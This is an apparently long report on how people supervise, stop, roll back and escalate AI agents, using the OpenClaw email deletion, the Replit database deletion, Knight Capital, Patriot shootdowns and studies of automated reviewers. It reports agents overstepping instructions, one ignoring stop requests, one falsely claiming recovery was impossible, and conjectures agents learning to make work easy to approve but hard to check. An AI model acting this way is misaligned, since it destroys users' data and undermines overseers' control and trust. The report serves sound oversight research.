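| The way a request is presented affects approval | Measured in the consent ledger experiment |
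| People prefer systems that encourage less scrutiny | Measured for chatbots: users preferred and trusted models that agreed with them too readily |
| Developers train agents on careless approvals | Plausible, but nobody has shown how much such approvals count |
| Agents therefore learn to produce work that is easy to approve and hard to check | Conjecture |
| Review then gets worse, and the cycle repeats | Conjecture |

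A simple model shows how the conjectured part could work. Suppose an agent describes its requests in one of two styles, which start out equally common and have approval rates *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub>. The developer repeatedly retrains the agent on approved requests only, and each time the agent reproduces the styles in the proportions found among them. After *n* rounds, the ratio of the first style to the second is

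(*a*<sub>1</sub> / *a*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>*n*</sup>

In Hossain and colleagues' test of the consent ledger, volunteers approved 91.7% of legitimate requests when they saw a short description and 85.8% when they saw the ledger. If 1 request in 200 is unsafe, as at the payments company, the overall approval rates are 91.5% and 85.5%. After 20 rounds, about 80% of the agent's requests would come with the short description, which led people to approve more than twice as many unsafe requests as the ledger did. Almost all of the pressure toward this style comes from legitimate requests, which make up 199 of every 200, so the agent would learn it without ever having tried to get a harmful request approved.

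The model assumes that the agent controls what the reviewer sees. A company can remove that control by getting the facts from a separate monitor, as in the ledger experiment. Real training also uses other signals, such as test results. Mitchell and colleagues note that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other models. They therefore doubt that human feedback can correct agents, but the trend also weakens the loop they describe, because human approvals then have less influence on training. They suggest checking whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user shows signs of fatigue, which would directly test the conjecture.

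Approvals can also affect later runs without any training. If the payments supervisor approves the fraudster's account number and the software stores it as the supplier's known account, next month's payment will match the records and raise no alarm. Similarly, a mistaken rule in a file of standing instructions affects every later run. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues constantly revised such a file and called it "the most important asset". These effects follow directly from how the software stores decisions. They are also easier to correct than a tendency acquired in training, since someone can edit the file or the list of permissions.

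### People adapt, tools improve, agents improve

One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues consider is that people may adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. The Norwegian trial detected no lasting harm, which is mildly encouraging on this point. But in Dissanayake and colleagues' programming experiment, people with more experience of AI agents were no better at resolving silent defects, so familiarity alone may not be enough.

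Better tools might also solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and several of their proposals are tools. But they argue that explanations take up attention that people are already short of, and that a wrong explanation can increase misplaced trust. The interfaces described earlier support both views, because the consent ledger reduced unsafe approvals while the green ticks raised misplaced confidence.

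The most consequential objection is that agents will become better aligned, meaning they will more reliably do what people want, and so need less supervision. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated advances large enough to make oversight unnecessary. They add that training on users' preferences won't be enough, because users tend to prefer fluent and agreeable output even when it makes them less sceptical.

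For routine approvals, however, the arithmetic supports the objection. The reviewer who stops 60% of wrong payments and 6% of right ones is worth about €1,900 a day before wages when 1 payment in 200 is wrong, but nothing when 1 in 1,000 is. At 1 in 2,000, the reviewer costs the company about €240 a day, and the company should stop requiring approval for every payment. This assumes that errors become rarer without becoming more expensive. The company would still need someone to deal with the remaining errors, and that person would have even less practice than today's reviewer.

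### Practice without AI and separate roles

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator if that is impractical. Mitchell and colleagues likewise recommend regular work without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues add that hospitals should separately record performance with and without the AI tool, so that a good combined result doesn't hide a decline in what people can do alone.

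The Polish study supports this advice less than one might expect. After the doctors got the AI tool, they still performed 648 of 1,382 colonoscopies (47%) without it. If their results declined because they lost skill, working without AI nearly half the time didn't prevent the loss. If the cause was workload, the study doesn't show whether practice is necessary. Practice may well help more when supervisors would otherwise never do the work, but that needs testing.

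The kind of practice probably matters too. An accountant who makes 20 payments a week by hand, at four minutes each, spends 80 minutes on them and stays familiar with the invoices and suppliers. But if 1 case in 200 involves a fraud or a duplicate, the accountant will see one only about every ten weeks. Simulations can provide more of these cases, with errors known only to the trainer. No simulator can include faults that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge wanted training to teach general problem-solving strategies as well as responses to particular faults.

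The person who uses an agent usually also supervises it, which gives them a motive to approve its actions, since each refusal delays their own work. Mitchell and colleagues propose that the overseer should be someone who doesn't benefit from the output, and that companies shouldn't judge overseers by how much work they let through. This arrangement still works when the overseer is tired, though Mitchell and colleagues give no figures for its effect.

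An independent overseer usually knows less about the task. The developers found it hard to review code they had set an agent to write, and an outsider wouldn't even know what the user had wanted. An overseer with no stake in a payment may also refuse too many, because they lose nothing by stopping it. If the share of correct payments refused rose from 6% to 12%, that would cost the company about €480 more a day. The company could instead divide the checks according to what each person knows. The employee who ordered the goods can confirm that a second delivery arrived, and someone with no stake in the order can phone the supplier about the new bank details.

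## Stopping, undoing and taking over

If a supplier says on the phone that its bank details haven't changed, someone has to stop the agent before it pays. By then the agent may have handed work to other agents, put jobs in a queue and sent instructions to the bank. A command that stops one of these may leave the others running. Supervisors have five kinds of measure, and each acts on a different part of the workflow.

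| Measure | What it changes | What it can leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the agent in words to stop | The material the model works from | An agent that carries on regardless |
| Terminating the process | The program that runs the agent's loop | Calls already sent, separate programs, jobs that restart |
| Withdrawing credentials (passwords and access keys) | Whether outside systems accept further calls | Everything those systems have already accepted |
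| Rollback | One system, which returns to its state before an action | Effects in every other system |
| Compensation, such as a refund | The size of the loss | The original effect and the cost of making up for it |

### A request in words and a command

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. The agent ran on a Mac mini, and she gave it instructions through a chat app on her phone. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses the model's working material to make room. The instruction to wait was lost during compaction, and the agent started deleting emails. TechBriefly (2026) reports that it deleted more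 than 200.

Yue could see what was happening because the agent's commands appeared in the chat. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes her screenshot, in which one command is labelled a "nuclear option" for everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of emails to keep. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept deleting emails. She had to run to the Mac mini to terminate the agent, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026).

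Yet she could apparently have stopped it from her phone. PC Gamer quotes a reply telling Yue that the single word "stop" aborts a run, and that a user with several queued tasks should send it several times. Yue had sent the word only as part of longer messages. OpenClaw's harness acts directly on certain exact phrases and passes everything else to the model as text. According to the release notes (OpenClaw, 2026), version 2026.2.24, numbered for the day after her post, added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to those phrases. All three of her messages are on the current list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*. A message such as "stop, those are the wrong emails" is still only a request to the model, which by default receives it just before producing its next step.

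The story rests on Yue's own posts, and PC Gamer wondered whether it was real. The phrases in the new version of OpenClaw match hers so closely that its developers probably took the story seriously. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that Yue called it a "rookie mistake" to go straight from the test inbox to the full one. Yan draws the more general lesson that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. That applies to Yue's first instruction as well as to her attempts to stop the agent. A longer list of phrases helps, but a stop button that doesn't involve the model would serve a person in a hurry better.

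### Sub-agents, queues and restarts

Even if the harness recognises a stop command, the command must also reach everything the agent has started. By default, an OpenClaw agent can have up to five sub-agents working on parts of its task, and these can start others, up to five levels deep, with at most eight running at once. OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* lists several stop commands that differ in reach. Typing "/stop" in the chat ends the session's work, empties its queues and cancels its active sub-agents. A command aimed at one run cancels that run and its sub-agents but leaves unrelated queues alone. One of the abort commands that other programs can send doesn't reach the sub-agents unless it names a run. Sub-agents also keep running if the agent that started them finishes or times out.

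Stopping programs that the agent has launched in the background requires a separate command, which the user has to ask the agent to run. This is a problem if the agent isn't following instructions.

Terminating the process may not stop a run permanently either. When OpenClaw's central program, the Gateway, restarts, recently interrupted sub-agents resume automatically, even if someone had killed the program abruptly. OpenClaw's *Release notes* (2026) present this as a reliability improvement, which it is after a power cut. But a supervisor who shut down the computer to stop a harmful run also has to cancel its tasks, or the harm may continue when the computer is switched back on.

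OpenClaw reports an incomplete cancellation as an error and counts the sub-agents it failed to stop. Its documentation warns that an acknowledged request doesn't mean everything stopped immediately. The supervisor therefore has to check the outside system too, where some actions may be impossible to interrupt. Machine control has the same problem. tl-elliptec's *The stop() command*, part of the manual for a motor-control library, explains that a stop has to go ahead of queued commands, or it would arrive after the movement it was meant to interrupt. Even then, a motor ordered to move to a fixed position completes the move.

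Once a bank has accepted a payment, cancelling the agent won't bring the money back. Revoking the agent's credentials can still stop new payments, including those from sub-agents the supervisor doesn't know about, but only if the bank checks the credentials on every call and the sub-agents have no others. Revoking them also blocks the agent's legitimate payments.

### Rollback and its limits

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told it not to change any code without permission, but it deleted his production database, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). The agent produced messages confirming the deletion and stating that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database.

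The agent's answer was false. Lemkin tried the rollback and it worked, according to his post, which LatestLY reproduces. The Stack found that Replit's introductory documentation described the function as returning an application to an earlier checkpoint and reversing database changes. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either invented its answer or not known about the recovery options. Either way, a user who believed the agent could have given up recoverable data. Replit then began separating test databases from production databases automatically and improved its rollback system.

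Replit's rollback discards everything after the checkpoint, including good edits and the conversation with the agent. Anyone who wants to find out later what went wrong should save the trace first.

A rollback also can't undo effects outside the system it restores. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, give the example of a rollback that restores a code repository while a message the agent sent remains public. They looked for safeguards in 63 public papers and documents about agents. Of these, 37 clearly showed that the agent's actions were recorded, but only 2 clearly showed a way to recover from a wrong action. The sample isn't representative, and companies may have recovery tools that they don't describe in public. Still, a company that chooses an agent from such documents will learn much more about how the agent's actions are recorded than about how to recover from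 the harmful ones.

When an action can't be rolled back, the company has to compensate, for instance by sending a correction after a wrong email or asking a supplier to return money. Compensation often depends on someone else's cooperation, and it can't reverse the disclosure of a confidential message that has already been read.

### When stopping or undoing makes things worse

Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of an error in its automated trading system. The firm had installed new code on seven of its eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth, which still contained an old function called Power Peg. The new code reused a flag (a marker attached to orders) that had once switched Power Peg on. According to findings quoted in Varma's *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, when flagged orders arrived, the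 eighth server sent order after order to the market without checking how many shares it had already traded.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) reports that before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned a Power Peg error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, staff looked for the cause while the system kept sending orders. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so Power Peg now ran on those servers too.

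The staff had in effect rolled back the code but not the orders, and the old version had been harmless only as long as nobody used the flag. A safe state is one in which a system does no further harm while people work out what to do. Whether an earlier version is safe depends on what the systems around it are doing now.

Knight stopped sending orders altogether after about 45 minutes. It could presumably have done so earlier, though it would have had to turn customers away. Stopping still left the firm exposed to further losses. Courthouse News reports that Knight had sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 for customers, and was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold shares of other companies without owning them. Any movement in prices could add to the loss until the firm had closed these positions. The eventual loss averaged about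 $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes, far more than most firms would lose by suspending trading while they looked for the fault.

### The person's ability and the action's feasibility

An intervention can fail because the supervisor is unable to act or because no suitable action exists. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls the supervisor's ability to act "oversight capability". This includes their authority, skill, willingness to act, understanding of the situation and coordination with others. "Intervention feasibility" covers whether an action is available, whether it would deal with the risk, and how much effort, cost and danger it involves.

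| Case | What was visible | Available command | What ended the harm | What the people lacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue's email | The agent's commands in the chat | The word "stop" on its own | Termination at the computer | The exact command |
| Replit | The agent's admission | Rollback | Rollback | A true account of the recovery options |
| Knight Capital | Unread emails, then a flood of orders | Stopping all orders | Stopping all orders, then closing the positions | A diagnosis, or a procedure for acting without one |

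In all three cases, the people involved had a feasible action and the authority to take it, but they lacked knowledge. At Knight, the gap was partly organisational. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* notes that the regulator faulted the firm for having no procedures to guide employees through such an incident. At PocketOS, by contrast, even a skilled supervisor had no way to stop or reverse the nine-second deletion at the time.

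The distinction helps a company decide whether to train people or change the system, though it isn't always sharp. Yue didn't know the right phrase, which counts as a lack of skill, but OpenClaw dealt with it by changing the software. Willingness is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear on any diagram. An employee who can halt all payments may hesitate if a false alarm would bring a reprimand. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found that it could become unclear which of the two designated overseers was responsible. Each may then wait for the other to act.

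### Agents that repair the damage

People are slow to undo what agents do quickly, so some researchers want agents to help with repairs. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, studied how people would want an agent to recover after causing harm. They describe recovery as a search for the best route from a harmful state to a safe one. If τ is a sequence of actions and *R*(τ) is a score for how well it matches what people value, the best policy π* is

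π* = arg max<sub>π</sub> E[*R*(τ)], provided that τ ends in a safe state

It is the way of acting that earns the highest average score among those that end safely. Several ways may end safely. For example, an agent that has installed malicious software could disconnect the computer, restore a backup or wipe the disk.

To find out what people value, the researchers had a language model write 775 scenarios in which an agent had done harm. Twenty people with programming skills compared recovery plans and explained their choices, and the researchers used these responses to identify eight qualities of a good plan. In a second round, 230 people rated pairs of plans for these qualities and chose the plan they would want, which produced 1,130 comparisons. A logistic regression estimated how each rating affected the choice when the other seven stayed the same. An extra point for speed, on a five-point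 scale, raised the odds of choosing a plan by about 29%. An extra point for focus, meaning no unnecessary changes, raised them by 28%, while one for comprehensiveness lowered them by 27%. People's ratings of how likely a plan was to succeed had no measurable effect on their choice.

People may still care whether a repair is complete and whether it works. Thorough plans probably also got high ratings for success and for preventing a repeat, and a regression has trouble separating the effects of qualities that occur together. Agreement between raters was also low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.15 on the 130 pairs that two people judged, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Li and colleagues attribute this to real differences in values, although hurried ratings would also produce low agreement. Priorities varied by setting, with speed mattering more in traffic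 routing, and communication and user choice mattering more in mental health support.

The researchers then built BackBench, a set of 50 recovery tasks on a virtual Linux desktop. In one, an agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee data in a public chat channel. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, and had either 15 or 50 steps to repair the damage. One version acted directly. The other two first wrote ten plans, and a second model selected one. In one of these versions, the selector used the list of eight qualities, and in the other it was trained on the 1,130 comparisons. Thirty people compared pairs of videos of the attempts and judged which attempt was better. From their choices, the researchers estimate that people would prefer the version with the trained selector to the basic agent 67% of the time, and the version with the list 61% of the time. The advantage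 was clearest when the agent had only 15 steps.

These percentages measure which attempt people preferred, not how often an agent fully repaired the damage. The test also told the agent that it had caused harm, so it did not measure detection of the harm. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some damage is irreversible. Preferences can also be a poor guide. For example, what Knight's staff did to the seven servers targeted the suspected cause and would have seemed sensible.

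An agent repairing its own damage also needs access to the affected systems, which the supervisor may have just withdrawn. A company could give a separate agent permission to recall payments but not to make them. That agent could work through a long list of recalls faster than an accountant.

### A batch of supplier payments

Suppose the payments company pays 60 suppliers in one batch, starting at 14:00. Three sub-agents together send one payment every ten seconds. An import error has moved the column of account numbers down one row, so each supplier's money goes to another supplier on the list. The supervisor notices at 14:05, when 30 payments have gone out.

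If the supervisor tells the main agent to check the account numbers, the instruction might not reach the sub-agents for some time. Six more payments go out during each minute of delay, which adds twelve minutes of work if each recall takes two minutes to enter. The supervisor should therefore first withdraw the agent's payment permission at the bank, then cancel the run along with its sub-agents and queues so that nothing resumes when the permission is restored. The supervisor needs a separate login to enter the recalls because the agent's login will no longer work.

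Stopping keeps the other 30 payments from going to the wrong account, but it can leave the records wrong. If the software marked all 60 invoices as paid at the start, 30 suppliers will go unpaid while the records show them as paid. If it marks each invoice only after the bank confirms the payment, an interruption between the two steps leaves a paid invoice marked as open, and the next run may pay it again. A unique reference for each payment prevents the second payment if the bank rejects repeated references. The agent could also finish the payment in progress before it stops, but here that would send one more payment to the wrong account.

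The batch is in a safe state once no payment can leave, no cancelled job can restart, and the status of every invoice matches the bank's records. Restoring the accounting system to 13:59 would not achieve this, because it would erase the record of 30 payments while the money stayed in the wrong accounts. The system's records would then not match what had actually happened, as was the case at Knight.

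By 14:08 the supervisor has the bank's list of payments. Thirty recalls would take one person an hour, but the recall period ends just after 14:30 for the first payment and at 14:35 for the last. One person can recall 13 at most and should give priority to the largest. Three people with ten recalls each would finish by 14:28. For any payments they miss, the company has to ask the recipients to return the money or deduct it from their next invoices. Meanwhile it also has to pay the right suppliers, so it temporarily pays those amounts twice.

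A colleague who takes over the batch needs to know which payments the bank has confirmed, which have been recalled and which were never sent. They also need the correct account numbers, the due dates, a list of suppliers who have already received a payment notice, and confirmation that no part of the agent can still act. Gaube and colleagues point out that a handover is safe only if the person taking over has enough situation awareness, which took Bainbridge's plant operators 15 to 30 minutes to acquire. The agent's own report is a poor substitute for that awareness, and a terminated agent may not write one. The harness can record each payment before sending it and again when the bank answers. The colleague then only has to investigate payments that have the first entry but not the second.

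The 30 unsent payments can usually wait while the colleague reads the records, but the recalls have to begin before anyone knows why the column moved.

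## Human-on-the-loop designs and escalation

In the batch of misdirected payments, 30 had gone out before the supervisor noticed. A company can try to shorten that delay with supervision by exception, in which software watches the agent and calls a person only when something looks wrong. The person then reads a few payments a day instead of 400, but depends on the software to flag the bad ones.

### How a flag becomes a decision

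In the case of the fraudster's email, supervision by exception would work like this:

1. The agent works without waiting while a monitor reads each tool call and its result.
2. A rule or a model checks each step. A rule might flag every payment to an account number less than 30 days old. A model estimates how likely a step is to be wrong and flags it if the estimate exceeds a threshold that the company has set.
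3. The monitor sends an alarm to a reviewer, ideally together with the email that contained the new number.
4. The reviewer phones the supplier, then approves the payment, refuses it or takes over the task.
5. The harness carries out the decision. Until then it either holds the payment or lets it go, and the agent either waits or carries on with other invoices.

A lower threshold catches more errors but sends more cases to the reviewers, whose queue can then outlast the intervention window.

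The reviewer also has to correct the source of the error. If they refuse the payment but leave the fraudster's account number in the supplier file, the next payment will go to the same account. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found this pattern among 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 29 of the runs (31%), an agent, a tool or a verifier flagged a problem, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agents made a new plan that changed the next step but still relied on the same false assumption, so the problem came back in another form.

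The sample contains only failed runs, so it leaves out any in which a flag led to a successful repair. No people took part, and a language model classified the runs without a human check. The study therefore cannot show how often flags work, but it does show that an error can persist even after it is flagged and the flag gets a response.

### Holding a flagged action or letting it run

A pause design holds a flagged payment until a reviewer responds, which keeps a human in the loop for flagged cases and on the loop for the rest. A veto design lets the payment go out and gives the reviewer 30 minutes to recall it. If the reviewer is at lunch for those 30 minutes, the payment becomes final under the veto design but stays unpaid under the pause design.

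Suppose the monitor flags three payments a day, half of them wrong, and one alarm in ten goes unanswered. If a wrong payment costs €2,000 and a late one €20, as before, unanswered alarms cost the company about €300 a day under the veto design and €3 under the pause design. A company whose payments can wait should therefore hold the flagged ones.

Holding a flagged payment doesn't necessarily stop the agent from taking steps that depend on it, such as notifying the supplier. The harness has to identify those steps and hold them too.

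Vetoes make more sense when waiting is dangerous. An air-defence crew that pauses to investigate an incoming missile may not survive the pause.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and fires missiles at those it identifies as threats. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), one was a British Tornado, whose two crew members died in late March, and the other was a US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot died in early April.

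The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. The operators' role was close to that of a supervisor who lets the system's decisions stand unless there is a reason to overrule them.

The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when the Patriot's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at the battery. According to the British Ministry of Defence's report on the loss, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the system's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered types from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado should also have answered a coded radio query that identifies friendly aircraft, but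 it didn't, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show.

The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But crews had learned to react quickly and engage early, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules, and found no negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

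In the British account, the crew launched the missile themselves, so this was not purely a case of an unused veto. Requiring human approval would have made little difference, because the crew believed the classification. They also had little to check it against. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The Ministry of Defence thought this picture would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

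Rare threats made the errors harder to avoid. Over 30 days, the Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Two mistaken shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is a very low error rate, but 2 of the 11 targets engaged were friendly. The Defense Science Board considered the automatic protocol suitable for heavy missile attacks, which did not occur in this war. It recommended more operator control, along with changes to the software, displays and training. It also called for repairs to the identification system and better sharing of information between air-defence units, without which a crew with more control would still have seen the same wrong symbol.

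### How experienced users supervise an agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how closely users of the coding agent Claude Code supervise it, and how this varies with their experience. Users could approve each action or switch to full automatic approval, and they could interrupt the agent at any time.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
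| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Half of all turns took less than about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% took more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in late September.

Anthropic interprets these figures as a change in how users supervise the agent as they gain experience. New users approve actions one by one, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something needs correcting. This is a move from in-the-loop to on-the-loop oversight, and the rise in interruptions suggests that at least some users are still watching. The Decoder was more sceptical, concluding from the same data that experienced users give the agent more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

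The interruption rate doesn't measure whether supervisors can intervene in time. Users who approve every action can stop the agent by refusing a request, but users on automatic approval have to interrupt it, so a shift to automatic approval could raise the rate even if people stopped the agent no more often. Many interruptions also have little to do with preventing harm. In 32% of them the user was supplying technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much. Nobody measured how many harmful actions went uninterrupted.

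The experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These users may have differed from the rest from the start. They may also have given the agent harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges.

Agents can start an escalation themselves. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 11% of stops were requests for approval. These questions spare the supervisor from having to watch, but an agent asks only when it registers some uncertainty, which the agent that paid 30 suppliers from a misaligned column did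 not.

### An automated reviewer and its error rates

Anthropic's automated reviewer, auto mode, is meant to stop dangerous actions that go beyond what the user wanted, without the interruptions that led people to switch off permission prompts. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a similar arrangement in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, where a separate agent reviews requests to cross a permission boundary.

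In tests published with the launch, the reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's own agents. It missed 17% of the 52 real cases of overreach mentioned earlier. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%. The 52 cases include only overreach that someone noticed, and the reviewer may do better or worse on overreach that nobody noticed.

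Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what the reviewer replaces. Anthropic called the reviewer a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise approve everything automatically, but arguably a step back for those who check each action carefully. The company advised against using it in place of careful human review on high-stakes systems.

Most people may not review permission prompts carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who worked with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while an automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

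| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

A person who checked everything the software allowed would have caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands it missed. But if a person had needed to confirm each block, and had judged as these testers did, 800 dangerous commands would have gone through despite the software catching them. The 800 figure is a worst case, because people would probably look harder at a command marked as dangerous than at a routine prompt.

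The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is more direct evidence of approval fatigue than the shorter experiments could provide, though people who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve commands from the start. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so a careful owner would probably catch more than 13.6%. Anthropic, which reported the results, also sells the product. These problems are unlikely to reverse a gap as large as the one between 13.6% and 89%.

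### Two stages in the payments example

Suppose the payments company puts a filter with these error rates in front of a human reviewer. The filter flags 83% of the 2 wrong payments a day, or about 1.7, and 0.4% of the 398 correct ones, or about 1.6. The reviewer receives about 3 payments a day instead of 400, and about half of them are wrong.

If the filter flags a share *s* of the wrong payments and the reviewer stops a share *d* of those, together they stop *s* × *d* of all wrong payments. Here the filter flags 83%, so with a reviewer who catches 60%, as in the earlier calculations, the share stopped is 0.83 × 0.60, or about 50%. A person who reviewed all 400 payments at the same detection rate would stop 60%. To match that with the filter, the reviewer has to catch 0.60/0.83, or about 72%, of the wrong payments it flags.

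The calculation makes several assumptions:

- The filter's error rates carry over from coding to payments.
- Every payment passes through the filter.
- Flagged payments wait for a decision.
- The errors that the filter flags are no easier or harder for a person to recognise than the rest.

Because the sample is small, the true miss rate could be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Across that range, the reviewer would need to catch between 66% and 86% of the flagged errors to break even.

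A rate of 72% is achievable, but a flag alone may not be enough to reach it. In the consent ledger experiment, only the volunteers who saw the ledger exceeded 72%, and Yan's model-assisted group fell well short of it.

Detection isn't the only thing that matters to the company, though.

| Arrangement | Wrong payments stopped per day | Right payments stopped per day | Payments a person reads | Value per day, before wages |
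|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews everything | 1.2 | 24 | 400 | about €1,900 |
| The filter flags, a person decides | 1.0 | 0.1 | 3 | about €2,000 |
| The filter blocks without asking | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0 | about €3,300 |

The two-stage arrangement stops fewer wrong payments than full review but is worth slightly more, because it hardly delays any right ones. At four minutes per payment, it also takes about 13 minutes of review a day, compared with almost 27 hours for full review. Letting the filter block payments without human review is worth even more. A reviewer who can release flagged payments saves the company at most €32 a day in unnecessary delays but, at a 60% detection rate, releases wrong payments worth about €1,300.

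Anthropic's published system is closest to the last row. The system itself denies the action, and the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. The system calls a person only after three denials in a row or 20 in a session, and if no one is available, it ends the run. At about three denials a day, a payments agent in one continuous session would reach 20 after about six working days. If the company started a new session every morning, the system might never call anyone unless the agent was denied three times in a row.

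This works well if the agent has a safe alternative, such as asking the supplier for confirmation. Otherwise, the invoice stays unpaid until somebody reads the list of denials, so the company still needs a person to do that.

### Two agents with nearly the same accuracy

A company can also use the agent's own confidence to decide which cases a person should see. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested this with clinical audits. An agent searched a patient's record to answer questions such as whether the patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It gave each verdict with a percentage confidence. Verdicts with confidence above a threshold would stand, and the rest would go to a clinician.

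If the agent handles a share *c* of the cases alone and gets a share *a* of those right, and if the human review gets a share *h* of the others right, the reliability of the whole arrangement is

*R* = *ca* + (1 − *c*)*h*

The researchers ran 16 systems on 750 cases. They chose each system's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half, with a target reliability of 76%. Two of the systems were almost equally accurate on their own.

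| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Cases sent to a person to qualify for the 76% target | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest human success rate at which it still qualifies | 81% | 68% |

The two systems were equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more human review than Sonnet 5 because its confidence was a poorer guide to its errors. Given one right and one wrong verdict, Sonnet 5 had stated more confidence in the right one about 68% of the time and GPT-5.4 about 60%, where chance would give 50%. The formula implies that about 84% of the verdicts Sonnet 5 did not escalate were right, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4.

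The size of the gap is less certain than its cause. An agent that states only a few different percentages allows only a few thresholds, so the company may have to send many more cases to review than the target requires. Both systems here ended well above 76%. In another pair with equal accuracy, the system with the more informative confidence needed more review, 61.9% against 33.9%, because its nearest usable threshold was very strict. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence values and could meet the target only by sending every case to a person.

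No clinician reviewed these cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that human review would get 90% of them right, and the last row of the table shows how much that assumption matters. By a rough calculation from the published figures, a clinician who accepted the agent's verdict on every escalated case would be right about half the time with Sonnet 5 and two-thirds of the time with GPT-5.4, so neither arrangement would qualify. The audits were also retrospective, so patients were not affected while a case waited for review. When a supervisor has a veto on live payments, an escalated case that nobody reaches in time also counts as a failure.

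### When flags help and when they hide errors

Escalation helps most when the person knows, or can find out, something that the software can't. A reviewer who phones a supplier about new bank details has better evidence than any model that reads the email. By contrast, the Patriot crew had little information beyond the system's own classification. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents. Users can judge a plan against what they want, which they know better than the agent does. Plans also contain more to disagree with, which may explain some of the difference.

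The person also needs an alarm that comes early enough and a command that works. With both, a reviewer who gets three flagged payments a day can spend twenty minutes on each, which no one could do for 400 a day.
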